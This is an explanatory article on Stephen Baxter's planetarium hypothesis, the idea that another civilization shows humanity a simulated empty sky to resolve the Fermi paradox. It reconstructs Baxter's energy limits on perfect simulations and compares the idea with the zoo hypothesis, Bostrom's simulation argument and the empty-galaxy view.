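# The planetarium hypothesis: a simulated sky as an answer to the Fermi paradox

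## The silent sky and Baxter's proposal

The planetarium hypothesis is the proposal that the universe looks empty because another civilization is showing us a false one. Stephen Baxter, a British science fiction writer with a background in mathematics and engineering, put it forward in *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (2001) and estimated how much energy the deception would take. He concluded that a civilization with the resources of a whole galaxy could fool humanity as it is now, but that nobody could fool a human culture spread across about 100 light years.

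A planetarium in this sense is an artificial environment, physical or computed, whose builders want the people inside it to believe they are alone in the universe. The idea is meant to resolve the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations are common and old and the lack of any sign of them.

### Why the silence needs explaining

The name "Fermi paradox" goes back to a lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in the summer of 1950. The physicist Enrico Fermi and three colleagues had been joking about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed aliens for the city's missing trash cans. After the conversation had moved on, Fermi suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?" In *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens* (2015), a survey of 75 proposed answers, Stephen Webb reports that Herbert York, one of the colleagues, remembered a series of rapid calculations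 after the question. Fermi concluded that aliens should have visited us long ago, and many times over.

Neither Fermi nor his companions published the calculations, but Webb guesses at them with a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake introduced in 1961. Suppose that one star forms in the galaxy each year, that half of all stars have planets, and that each of those stars has two planets fit for life. Suppose also that life and then intelligence arise on every such planet, and that one intelligent species in ten takes up interstellar communication and continues for a million years. These numbers give 100,000 civilizations communicating now. (Webb mistakenly prints a million, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Most of the inputs are optimistic guesses, but they show how easily a crowded galaxy follows from the assumption that the Earth isn't special.

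The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky described the problem in 1933, before Fermi did. It became a lively scientific dispute only in 1975, when Michael Hart published a paper in which he asked why there are no beings from outer space on Earth today.

In a talk at the British national science fiction convention in April 2001, Baxter argued that distance does not explain the absence of aliens. Susan Stepney's notes on the convention, *Paragon*, record his figures. He borrowed the argument from the physicist Frank Tipler. A probe would fly to a nearby star, mine material there, build copies of itself and send them on to further stars. With present technology, each flight would take about 10,000 years. Baxter allowed 500 years between arrival and the next launch, roughly the time from Columbus to the Moon landing. Because the raw materials at each new star would cost the senders nothing,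 they could fill the galaxy for less than the price of the Apollo programme.

Stepney wrote down the phrase "the galaxy is older than it is big". The galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so a wave of probes moving at a hundredth of the speed of light would cross it in 10 million years. That is about a hundred times as long as human beings have existed, but only about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

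These figures don't quite fit together. Stars in our neighbourhood are very roughly five light years apart, so a probe that takes 10,000 years per flight is moving at about a two-thousandth of the speed of light, not a hundredth. At that speed, with the 500-year stops, crossing the galaxy takes something like 200 million years. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, so even this slower expansion would need less than a fiftieth of the time available, and the argument survives the twentyfold error.

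Another step in the paradox's argument is weaker. In a 1984 magazine exchange that Webb retells, Robert Freitas pointed out that lemmings breed fast enough to cover the Earth within a few years, yet most of us have never seen one. By the logic of the paradox, lemmings do not exist. His point was that neither "they should be here" nor "we should see them" is a certainty. Small probes parked in the asteroid belt would almost certainly escape our notice.

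That reply works well if the question is only about quiet visitors, but less well for civilizations that build on a large scale. To describe these, Baxter used a classification by the Russian astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev. A K1 civilization commands the energy of a planet, a K2 civilization that of a star, and a K3 civilization that of a galaxy. According to Stepney's notes, Baxter reckoned that we could detect a civilization like our own within a few thousand light years, a K1 within 40,000 light years, a K2 in a nearby galaxy and a K3 anywhere. He said that an ant wandering round a swimming pool might not understand what it had found, but could hardly miss it. Yet radio astronomers had by then listened for more than forty years and heard nothing, and the Solar System looks untouched, with no sign that anyone has remodelled Venus or the Moon.

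Baxter's audience heard a different definition of the Kardashev classes from Kardashev's own. Kardashev classified civilizations by power, the energy they use each second. The talk notes define the classes by control of the *mass-energy* of a planet, star or galaxy, meaning the total energy that its matter would yield if someone converted all of it. The Sun shines with a power of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Its mass is equivalent to about 2 × 10⁴⁷ joules, which it would take some 15 trillion years to radiate at the present rate, a thousand times the age of the universe. So "a K2 civilization could do it" may mean that the builders could get enough energy from a star's light, or that they would have to consume the star to get it.

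On either definition, a K3 civilization is far beyond anything we know. *Lost in Time and Lost in Space*, an essay on the Centauri Dreams site, calculates that human energy use growing at 2% a year would match the galaxy's output in less than 3,000 years. As the essay notes, this is doubtful without faster-than-light travel. Light itself takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The calculation shows how soon distance would limit compound growth, but it gives no reason to think that K3 civilizations are common.

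Part of the appeal of a simulated sky is that less extravagant explanations for the silence tend to fail if even one civilization is an exception. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) observe in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves before they became noticeable, the paradox would be nearly as sharp, because the surviving 1% should still be visible. Baxter raised the same objection to one explanation after another in his talk. The builders of a simulated sky would control everything that reaches our telescopes, so they could hide all the other civilizations along with themselves, provided that none of the others broke in.

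That is a real advantage, though an easy one to get. Sandberg and colleagues also remark that people entertain such hypotheses because they would explain the silence, not because anything else makes them plausible, and this seems especially true of the planetarium hypothesis.

### What Baxter claimed in 2001

Baxter's seven-page paper appeared in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. The society lists it under 2001, but Webb and some later writers date it to 2000. In his abstract, Baxter suggests that the universe may be artificial, possibly a virtual-reality planetarium designed to make us think we are alone. He then says that we can use quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate the energy needed to run such simulations at various sizes and levels of quality.

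A K3 culture could therefore perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilization, but no conceivable virtual-reality generator could perfectly simulate one containing "a coherent human culture spanning ~100 light years".

Webb describes a perfect simulation as one that no conceivable test could distinguish from the original physical system. An imperfect simulation leaves out detail to save resources, so some test could in principle expose it. Baxter's upper limit applies only to perfect simulations. A human culture 100 light years across would know that it was not living in one, but its sky could still be an imperfect simulation.

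The proposal is also unusual because the limit means we could outgrow the simulation if we kept spreading out and checking. Since it can be tested in this way, Webb thinks it deserves to be called a "hypothesis". He doesn't use that word for the better-known suggestion that other civilizations watch us as if we were in a zoo, because he can think of no observation that would count against it.

Webb says Baxter offers the hypothesis as a possibility to be eliminated. Webb is also sure that Baxter does not think it true. He is inferring this, but the talk supports him. In Stepney's account, Baxter concedes that reality is the simpler explanation, but still urges people to "rush the fence" by pushing outward until either the illusion fails or the builders can no longer maintain it.

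In his abstract, Baxter says the builders aim to make the universe seem empty, but he does not explain why. Webb sets the question of motive aside while he goes through the physics. When he returns to it, he writes that it "verges on paranoia" to suppose that a K3 civilization would go to such trouble merely to persuade us that we are alone.

This gap matters less for ruling out planetaria than for showing that one is likely. Baxter can rule out some planetaria without knowing anything about alien psychology, because an upper limit on what builders can make holds whatever they want. To show that any planetarium is likely, he would need a reason to expect that a civilization with a galaxy at its disposal would use a good part of it to deceive one species, and he has not given one.

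The argument also depends on the builders living under the same physics as we do. If they have falsified the constants of nature that we measure from inside the simulation, our estimates of the resources they would need are worthless, as both Baxter and Webb admit.

### Forerunners in fiction

Fiction writers had explored similar ideas well before 2001. In Robert Heinlein's "Universe" (1941), the inhabitants of a spaceship on a multi-generation voyage discover that there is a universe outside it. In Isaac Asimov's "Ideas Die Hard" (1957), the first astronauts sent round the Moon find a huge canvas propped up with timber; psychologists have faked the trip to study its effects on the crew. The hero of Andrew Weiner's "The News from D-Street" (1986) learns that his familiar and oddly cramped world is generated by a computer program. In his talk, Baxter also named Greg Egan's *Quarantine* as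 an example of a related idea, that someone has sealed humanity off for its own safety or for everyone else's.

Baxter then used the idea in his story "Touching Centauri". According to Phil Friel's Tangent Online review, *Asimov's, August 2003*, the aliens in it are hiding, the whole visible universe is a computer simulation that conceals them, and a crazed genius crashes the simulation to force them into the open. Baxter's collection *Phase Space* (reissued in 2015) ends with a novella about an illusion on the same scale. The publisher says the illusion's purpose is to protect us from a fearful reality, whereas the abstract gives no motive.

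### Where the real world stops

The claim that we live in a planetarium can mean different things, depending on how much of what we take to be real actually is. Webb sorts the possibilities by where the boundary lies between human consciousness and the real outside world.

In the mildest version, the Earth and every part of the Solar System that we have visited are real, and only the stars and galaxies beyond are fake. Webb compares this false sky to the painted dome in *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero unknowingly lives in a fake town built for television. If the boundary between the real and the simulated is closer to us, people are real but some or all of the objects around them are simulations, as on the "holodeck" in *Star Trek*, a room that produces convincing imitations of material things. The boundary could also be at the skull, as in *The Matrix*, where machines feed false signals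 into human brains. In the most extreme version, the builders generate an entire universe in a single person's consciousness, and everyone else is simulated.

Webb likens this last version to solipsism, the view that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), classifies the whole planetarium hypothesis as one of the "solipsist solutions", alongside the zoo hypothesis. The label is loose, because even somebody alone in a planetarium is surrounded by a larger world with at least one other civilization in it. Ćirković himself describes such a civilization, crediting the builders with manipulating matter and energy on interstellar or galactic scales.

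Webb has one objection to all of these versions. When you see a thrown ball fall along a curve, you can suppose that the ball exists and obeys the law of gravity, or that some hidden system contains laws for simulating a ball that obeys the law of gravity. Both accounts fit what you see, but the second needs everything in the first plus the hidden system. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, favours the real ball. This seems a good reason not to believe in planetaria, but we would need a test to show that there are none.

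Baxter's energy estimates are meant to test the hypothesis, but they don't apply equally to every version of it. Webb and Stepney both report them as the energy needed to simulate a region of a given size, and Stepney's notes introduce them with the information needed "to generate a holodeck". The estimates therefore fit a simulation that reproduces everything in a volume of space, down to whatever detail an experimenter might examine.

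Builders who work directly on brains have a much easier job. They need to supply only the signals that nerves carry and consistent answers to whatever the victims investigate, though neither Webb nor Stepney gives a figure for that. The difficulty of putting a false sky around the real Solar System is harder to estimate. The builders don't have to simulate the interior, but they do have to produce the light, cosmic rays and neutrinos that seem to arrive from outside. Baxter mentioned all three in his talk as things that somebody would have to fake, but an estimate for simulating everything inside a sphere doesn't apply to faking only what seems to come from beyond it.

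## How large a perfect fake could be

Baxter reasons that a perfect simulation has to survive every conceivable test, so its builders must provide for all the information that the simulated region could hold. Handling information takes energy, so a civilization's energy supply limits the size of the region it can fake. To calculate this limit, we need to know how much information fits into a region and how much energy each bit requires.

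### What a region can hold

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is the greatest amount of information that a region of given size and energy can hold. If R is the radius of the smallest sphere that fits around a system and E is the system's total energy, the information I in bits obeys

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For ordinary matter E is just the mass times c², and the bound comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and each metre of radius.

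Quantum uncertainty limits how much information a box of fixed size and energy can hold. Storing more information requires more distinguishable states. Distinguishing positions more finely requires larger momenta, which take more energy, so a box with a fixed amount of energy has only a finite number of these states.

A hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms and a radius of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, so by the formula it can hold roughly two million bits. This is between Webb's figure of one megabit and the "about a megabyte" (eight megabits) in Stepney's notes in *Paragon*, and somewhat nearer to Webb's. A human body of 70 kilograms inside a sphere of one metre radius can hold about 2 × 10⁴⁵ bits, which agrees with Webb's 10⁴⁵.

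These figures are upper limits, and Webb concedes that natural systems seem to encode much less information than physics allows. The gap is enormous for large objects. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) applied the same bound to the whole Earth and got 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so that is nearly 10²⁵ bits per atom, although a single hydrogen atom can hold only two million bits. The bound grows with the region's size because it counts every arrangement the same energy could take anywhere inside the region, including many that never occur in an actual planet.

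Baxter's limits depend heavily on the assumption that the builders need enough storage for all the information a region could hold, rather than just the information it does hold. The argument for this is that the inhabitants might rearrange the matter around them in any way physics allows, and a perfect simulation would have to keep up. But the inhabitants are unlikely to test an arrangement as extreme as turning the Earth into a ball of radiation any time soon. If the builders only had to store the information actually there, every size limit below would be far larger.

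### What the information costs

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer gives off heat. Erasing a bit forces a register that could have been 0 or 1 into a single known state. This lowers the computer's entropy, so it must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much.

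At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills space, the limit is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. At room temperature it is about 110 times higher. A computer colder than 2.7 kelvin would need refrigeration, which would use at least as much energy as the lower temperature saved.

Multiplying the two formulas gives a handy rule. At 2.7 kelvin, writing out everything a region could hold costs the mass-energy of its contents multiplied by its radius divided by 0.135 millimetres. Anything wider than about a quarter of a millimetre therefore costs more energy to simulate perfectly than it contains. (Vazza's version of this ratio has the object's energy where its radius should be, and so he puts the threshold at about 25 proton masses. His figures for the Earth don't use that version and are right.)

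Vazza calculates that a perfect simulation of the Earth would take 2.55 × 10⁵² joules, about 47 billion times the Earth's own mass-energy. That is the mass-energy of some 140,000 Suns. Making a second Earth out of rock would take far less energy.

### The published sizes

The table gives the results Stepney wrote down at Baxter's talk, with Webb's historical examples for them. The energy budgets are the mass-energies of the Earth, the Sun, the Milky Way and the observable universe. The last two use Vazza's figures for mass and density.

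| Builders | Energy budget (joules) | Largest perfect simulation, from *Paragon* | Webb's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 5.4 × 10⁴¹ | 100 km | Too small for the Sumerian empire |
| K2 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 6,000 km | Enough for Columbus, perhaps not for Captain Cook |
| K3 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁹ | 100 AU | Enough for everyone until a probe went farther |
| A whole universe | 2.7 × 10⁷¹ | 100 light years | None |

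Stepney gives a K1 civilization's largest perfect fake a radius of 100 km, while Webb says it would reach a height of about 1 km and cover about 10,000 square kilometres of the Earth's surface, equal to a square 100 km on each side. He adds that a K1 civilization could still have fooled the Sumerians with an imperfect fake, since people of that time were unlikely to dig 200 metres down.

The examples make the scale easier to picture, but they cover only the Earth's surface. Columbus crossed about 6,000 km of ocean between the Canaries and the Bahamas, and he steered by the Sun and the stars. A perfect simulation of that stretch of ocean would not have included either.

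### A reconstruction of the arithmetic

The calculation below is a reconstruction, since neither Webb nor Stepney gives Baxter's working. It uses the Bekenstein bound and assumes that each bit requires energy only once, at the Landauer limit for 2.7 kelvin.

For K1, the Earth's mass-energy divided by the Landauer limit gives 2.1 × 10⁶⁴ bits. Webb's slab, 100 km square and 1 km thick, would have a mass of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ kilograms if it were made of rock of ordinary density. It fits into a sphere of 71 km radius, so it can hold 4.9 × 10⁶⁴ bits. That is 2.4 times the K1 figure, which is good agreement for such rough estimates. A solid ball of rock with a radius of 100 km would exceed the K1 figure more than a thousandfold, so Webb's slab is the better reading.

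The same method works for K2. The Sun's mass-energy is enough for 6.9 × 10⁶⁹ bits, and a slab of rock 6,000 km square and 1 km thick, ignoring the curve of the Earth, can hold 1.1 × 10⁷⁰. So the K2 figure probably also describes a thin layer of ground. It can't describe a complete planet, even though 6,000 km is close to the Earth's radius. The fit also suggests that Baxter meant mass-energy when he defined the Kardashev classes, and that his builders would have to consume their star.

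The K3 figure cannot be reproduced. Perfectly simulating a sphere with a radius of 100 AU takes about 10¹⁷ times the mass-energy of its contents. Vazza puts the Milky Way at 1.3 trillion solar masses, including dark matter. Converting all of that into energy would be enough to simulate a sphere of this size containing 3.9 Earth masses. That would cover the four rocky planets, but not Jupiter, at 318 Earth masses, or the Sun, at 333,000. A perfect simulation of the Solar System out to 100 AU would need the mass-energy of about 85,000 galaxies as massive as the Milky Way.

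Reading 100 AU as a width instead of a radius only halves the shortfall. A more generous method counts the energy needed to simulate each body within its own surface and ignores the space between bodies. The planets then fall within the available energy, but the Sun alone still requires about four Milky Ways' worth.

We can't derive the published K3 size of 100 AU from the method used to explain it without a further assumption, and neither Webb nor Stepney's notes supply one. Perhaps Baxter left out the interior of the Sun, much as the K1 and K2 slabs leave out the interior of the Earth, or perhaps he counted information in some other way.

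Baxter's main claim about K3 civilizations, that they could perfectly simulate "a world containing our present civilisation", holds up better if "world" means only the Earth, since one galaxy's mass-energy would be enough for about nine million such simulations. By the same estimate, the claim fails if "world" also includes the Sun.

Vazza uses the same physics to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a full simulation of the Earth is practically impossible because it would take a galactic amount of energy. A K3 civilization has that much energy by definition, so he and Baxter hardly disagree about the energy required. They differ over whether to take the possibility of such a civilization seriously.

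Vazza has a stronger objection: a simulation has to run. The energy budgets above cover writing the information only once, and he estimates that each further step would take about as much energy again. At that rate, a galaxy's energy could advance one perfect simulation of Earth by nine million steps (he puts it nearer to a million). Even at one step per second, which is far too coarse for a perfect simulation, the energy would run out in three and a half months. He also thinks 2.7 kelvin is very optimistic, because a computer packed tightly enough to do the job would run hot. He estimates that the heat would increase the energy needed for each bit by a factor of about ten million. The whole galaxy's energy would then be enough for roughly one step.

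A computer could in principle avoid these energy requirements by working reversibly, without erasing information, because the Landauer limit only sets the minimum energy needed for erasure. Vazza acknowledges this but replies that some logical operations discard information, as does error correction, which has to turn several faulty states into one correct state. Nobody knows how far the builders could reduce this remaining erasure, so the energy argument is much weaker than it would be if the Landauer limit applied to all computation.

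### What Voyager 1 has tested

Baxter said in his talk that we had "kicked rocks" as far out as Neptune, about 30 AU from the Sun. He was alluding to Samuel Johnson, who claimed to refute Bishop Berkeley's denial of matter by kicking a stone. Baxter expected a planetarium to be under the most stress at its boundary, so an expedition should look for faults there.

In his 2015 edition, Webb counted the space probe Voyager 1 as one such expedition. It was then 127 AU from home, beyond the K3 limit, and had not run into "a metal wall painted black". He concluded from this that we do not live in a perfect simulation, though we might live in an imperfect one.

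Voyager 1 has since travelled much farther. According to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *NASA's Voyager 1 probe is about to reach a distance* (2026), it was due to be exactly one light-day (25.9 billion kilometres, or 173 AU) from the Earth on 18 November 2026. It is moving at about 61,000 km/h, or between three and four AU a year.

Webb's inference is weaker than it looks, partly because it depends on the 100 AU limit, which is only as accurate as the energy budget behind it. Nearly all the mass in the Solar System is at the centre, so enlarging the sphere adds very little mass, and the energy required rises only in proportion to the radius. A sphere of 173 AU would need just 1.73 times as much energy as one of 100 AU. If the builders had taken over the Andromeda galaxy as well as ours, they could have made the sphere so large that Voyager 1 would not reach its edge until the 2030s. The same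 would be true if the mass of the Milky Way had been underestimated by a factor of two.

If the reconstruction above is right, a K3 civilization could never have had the resources to perfectly simulate a region that included the Sun, and we could have known this without launching anything.

Our evidence that Voyager 1 is beyond 100 AU is a radio signal that reaches Earth. If the builders ended their perfect region at exactly 100 AU, they would already have to produce starlight at the boundary, and they could also produce a faint radio signal there with plausible readings in it. Everybody inside would still be living in a perfect simulation. Webb's conclusion follows only if the perfect region has to include our machines as well as us.

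The readings themselves are some evidence against a fake. *BBC Sky at Night Magazine* dates Voyager 1's crossing of the heliopause, where the solar wind gives way to the gas between the stars, to 25 August 2012. This boundary is about 120 AU out, so the builders would have had to invent a convincing one beyond their supposed limit. Voyager 2 later crossed it in another direction. But the two probes have followed only two thin lines through an enormous volume, measuring particles and fields with a few instruments from the 1970s. A NASA official told Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, that "every point is a point that humanity has never seen before", so we have nothing independent to compare most of the readings with.

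Voyager 1 is currently returning no new readings. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reports that NASA lost the probe's data on 14 November, four days before the light-day milestone. As of its latest update, on 27 November, NASA was still receiving only the carrier signal. A similar fault in 2023 came from an onboard computer, and engineers took until the following June to restore normal operations. Ageing hardware is therefore a good explanation. If we counted every such fault as evidence of a simulated sky, the test would be worthless.

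The Voyagers have ruled out only a crude barrier along their two paths, within the distances they have travelled. That is a real result, but much smaller than Webb's.

### Why 100 light years would settle more

The outer limit has a better foundation. It assumes the builders can use all the energy in the observable universe, so no civilization could have more, provided that the builders live under the same physics as we do.

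Baxter's figure is also roughly consistent with the reconstruction. His abstract describes a culture "spanning" about 100 light years, which suggests a sphere with a radius of 50. The budget in the table, which counts dark energy as well as matter, would be enough to simulate a sphere of that size containing about 430 solar masses. The real stars in such a sphere have a total mass of very roughly 500 Suns. If 100 light years were the radius, the budget would fall short by a factor of about 20.

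Errors in the energy budget matter far less here than they did at 100 AU. Stars fill interstellar space more or less evenly, so a sphere twice as wide contains eight times the mass. The energy needed is proportional to the mass times the radius, so faking that sphere takes sixteen times as much. Builders with a thousand times the energy could therefore fake a region less than six times as wide. An error large enough to ruin the Voyager test would barely change this limit. The limit could still disappear altogether if the principle behind it is wrong, for example if the builders need only enough energy for the information a region actually holds, not the most it could hold.

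The other advantage is that people would be living throughout the region. A probe sends back only a small amount of data, which the builders could fabricate at the boundary. Settlers around a thousand stars could dig, build particle accelerators, measure the masses of their suns and compare results. The builders could not leave any settlers outside the perfect region and fake their messages home, because the settlers have to be deceived too.

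Baxter's 100-light-year limit depends on the culture being *coherent*. If each settlement stayed on its own planet, the builders could make a thousand separate perfect Earths and fill the gaps with something that took less energy. By Vazza's figure for one Earth, a thousand would take only about a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way's mass-energy. The limit would apply only if the settlers travelled between the stars and examined the space on the way.

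They would also have to be patient. A message takes a century to cross such a culture, so the people who began even a simple comparison of results between its edges would not live to see it finished. Voyager 1, at its present speed, would need almost 900,000 years to cover 50 light years. The probes in Baxter's talk, which take 10,000 years to reach the next star, would need about 100,000.

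## Other explanations: a zoo, a simulation, or nobody there

Baxter's limits show which planetaria could exist, but not whether a planetarium explains the silence better than other accounts. The closest alternatives are that aliens are leaving us alone on purpose, that we live in a simulation somebody made for other reasons, and that there is nobody else in the galaxy.

### The zoo

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astrophysicist John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that other civilizations have set us aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo. People sometimes leave land they could easily take over alone for the sake of the animals on it, and Ball thought aliens might treat us the same way. According to Universe Today's summary, he predicted that we will never find them because they do not want us to.

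In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Where Is Everybody?* (1985), Ball cited a reason aliens might hide from us. Kuiper and Morris had argued in 1977 that a superior civilization would "abort" our further development if it shared everything it knew, because we would have nothing left to discover. Nobody can say whether aliens would care about this, but Baxter's abstract doesn't give his builders any reason to hide.

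For most of its history the Earth had only microbes, and it isn't obvious why anyone would have protected them. Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987 offers a reason. In his model, which Webb describes, civilizations fill the galaxy before the Solar System even forms. They then stop expanding, and knowledge becomes their most valuable resource, so a planet with life is worth more to them as a source of information than as land. Fogg estimates that only 0.6% of stars have such a planet, so the civilizations lose little by leaving them alone. They agree on common rules, and they would have put the Earth off limits billions of years ago, when a visitor found primitive organisms here.

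Baxter raised the two standard objections to the zoo hypothesis in his 2001 talk. According to *Paragon*, he said that "only one Ferengi", one of the grasping traders of *Star Trek*, would be enough to break the cordon. He also asked why we don't see signs of the civilizations outside it.

The first objection to the zoo hypothesis is that civilizations with separate origins would all have had to keep the same rules, perhaps for billions of years. Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch raise it in a paper on whether the zoo is the only alternative to an empty galaxy, which Centauri Dreams discusses in *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024). Ronald Bracewell offered one possible answer, that the first civilization imposed its rules on all the later ones. Amri Wandel suggested instead that aliens are interested only in technological societies, so the embargo need last only a few thousand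 years or even a few hundred. A short embargo is easier to keep, but it doesn't explain why nobody settled here before it began.

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tested the idea of a galaxy-wide agreement with a simple computer model. He scattered civilizations over a ring of the galaxy and gave each a starting date and a lifetime. He counted two as connected if their lifetimes overlapped and a light signal from the older could reach the younger one's planet before the younger arose. The younger would then develop already knowing the older one's customs.

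When civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average, the model almost always produced several separate groups. About three formed even when civilizations were numerous and most arose within about a million years of the average date. When the dates were a hundred times more spread out, every civilization was on its own until there were more than 300. A single "Galactic Club" required an average lifetime of at least 250,000 years (the abstract gives several million), and the civilizations had to arise within a few million years of one another. There is no reason to expect evolution on separate planets to be that closely synchronized. Forgan had already argued in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) that one early civilization was unlikely to control the whole galaxy.

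Forgan also concludes, less convincingly, from the model that a single ancient, long-lived civilization could not unite the galaxy. His ring is about 65,000 light years across, so by his own rule a civilization that arose 65,000 years before all the others and never died out would be connected to all of them. He tested this case by combining a short average lifetime with a wide spread of lifetimes, which doesn't ensure that the first civilization is the one that lasts. The model therefore doesn't rule out Bracewell's early rule-maker, though later civilizations might hear the rules and ignore them. Forgan suspects that any uniform policy would have to be imposed through politics or force.

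Some people have tried to test the zoo hypothesis by contacting the supposed watchers. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) suggests sending a message to any civilization that is already observing us, and mentions an earlier website that invited such observers to get in touch, for instance by e-mail. A reply would settle the question, but silence wouldn't, because the observers might think we weren't ready for contact.

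The second objection, that we should see signs of civilizations outside the zoo, seems harder to answer. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, quoted in Centauri Dreams, doubt that even a very advanced society could hide all its inhabited planets and the waste heat of its industry. They add that some of its debris should have drifted into the Solar System by now. Evidence from other galaxies strengthens the objection. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilization using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. Zookeepers in the Milky Way could hardly have arranged that result, since the light left those galaxies long before there were humans to hide from.

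### What a false sky adds to the zoo

A planetarium answers the second objection completely, since its builders can omit waste heat, inhabited planets and activity in other galaxies from the sky they show us. They would have to stop real debris at the boundary or, if our whole world is computed, leave it out of the simulation.

It is less clear whether the planetarium also deals with the lone defector. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković prefers explanations that rely on a small number of independent causes. A gamma-ray burst that wipes out complex life across much of the galaxy is a single cause, but if every civilization separately destroys itself in a nuclear war, a great many causes must all happen to have the same result. He thinks the planetarium and the zoo both fail this test because they depend on "a large-scale cultural uniformity".

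He doesn't explain why this is true of the planetarium, and there is a fairly good reply. The zoo fails if anyone decides to send us a message. The planetarium has a single cause, one civilization guarding one boundary, and its builders don't need anyone else's agreement as long as they can intercept the message. They also don't have to coordinate across a galaxy, because a signal can cross a region with a radius of 100 AU in little more than a day.

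The builders need to be strong enough to keep out every rival who wants to get in, and united enough that none of their own people reveals the simulation. If a perfect simulation out to 100 AU uses up a galaxy's mass-energy, as Baxter's figures suggest, rivals in that galaxy would have little left to fight with. But the galaxy would then have room for only one civilization besides us, while the Fermi paradox begins with the expectation that civilizations are common. A less energy-intensive simulation would leave room for others, but the builders would then have to keep them out.

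### Bostrom's simulation argument

People often confuse Baxter's proposal with the simulation hypothesis, which has a different argument behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked it out in the same year as Baxter's talk and published it in 2003. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become "posthuman", meaning that they acquire most of the technology that physics allows.
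2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument is a matter of counting. Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, *g* the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history does, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

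*fgN* / (*fgN* + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, then *fgN* is 1,000, and 1,000 of every 1,001 people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom expects *N* to be enormous. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could run the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second if it left out physical detail nobody would notice. So unless *f* or *g* is close to zero, nearly everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation, and we have no reason to think we are among the exceptions. The argument also assumes that a suitably programmed computer would be conscious.

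If we are in such a simulation, we may see no aliens because they fall outside what the simulators chose to include. Ćirković compares this to present-day models of the Sun's interior, which ignore all the other stars.

Bostrom's simulators are interested in their own past, whereas Baxter's builders are aliens with an interest in deceiving us. In Bostrom's argument we are computer programs, but in some versions of the planetarium we are physical beings under a false sky. Baxter also needs a real universe with at least one other civilization in it, while Bostrom's simulators may have evolved on the only inhabited planet there has ever been and copied their own silent sky. If Bostrom is right, we can learn little about the real universe from our sky, but that doesn't make aliens any more likely.

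Baxter doesn't make a counting argument like Bostrom's, and it would be hard to make one for him. If each perfect planetarium needs a galaxy to itself, the people outside planetaria might well outnumber the people inside. Bostrom's argument works only because each of his simulations takes a small share of a civilization's computing power.

Even then it doesn't show that we are probably simulated, since the first or second statement may be the true one. The astronomer David Kipping tried to put a number on this. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combines those two statements into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever makes such simulations, and gives it even odds against the alternative. If nobody makes them, we are certainly in the real world. If there are *N* simulated worlds and one real one, the chance that ours is the real one is 1/(*N* + 1). Averaging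 the two cases gives

P(real) = 1/2 + 1/(2(*N* + 1))

With one simulation the probability that we are real is 75%, and with nine it is 55%. The probability that we are simulated approaches 50% as *N* grows but never reaches it. Taking into account that we haven't made any such simulations ourselves hardly changes the result. If we started making them, that would refute the first hypothesis and make it very probable that we are simulated too.

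The 50% ceiling follows from the even odds assumed at the start. Someone who gave the existence of such simulations only a one-in-three chance would get a ceiling of one third. Bostrom's suggestion that we divide our belief roughly evenly among his three statements gives about the same figure, so he and Kipping disagree much less than the headlines suggest. Kipping adds that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis because it is so much more complex, a concern that also applies to the planetarium hypothesis.

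### Perhaps nobody is there

The most mundane explanation, that nobody is out there, is also the most serious threat to Baxter's hypothesis. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us. The usual calculation with the Drake equation takes a single best guess for each factor, as if every guess were certain.

They use an invented example to show what goes wrong. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and that we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability of none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of cases, because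 a few low values can make the whole product small. The average number of civilizations is still 100, because a minority of very crowded galaxies make up for the empty ones.

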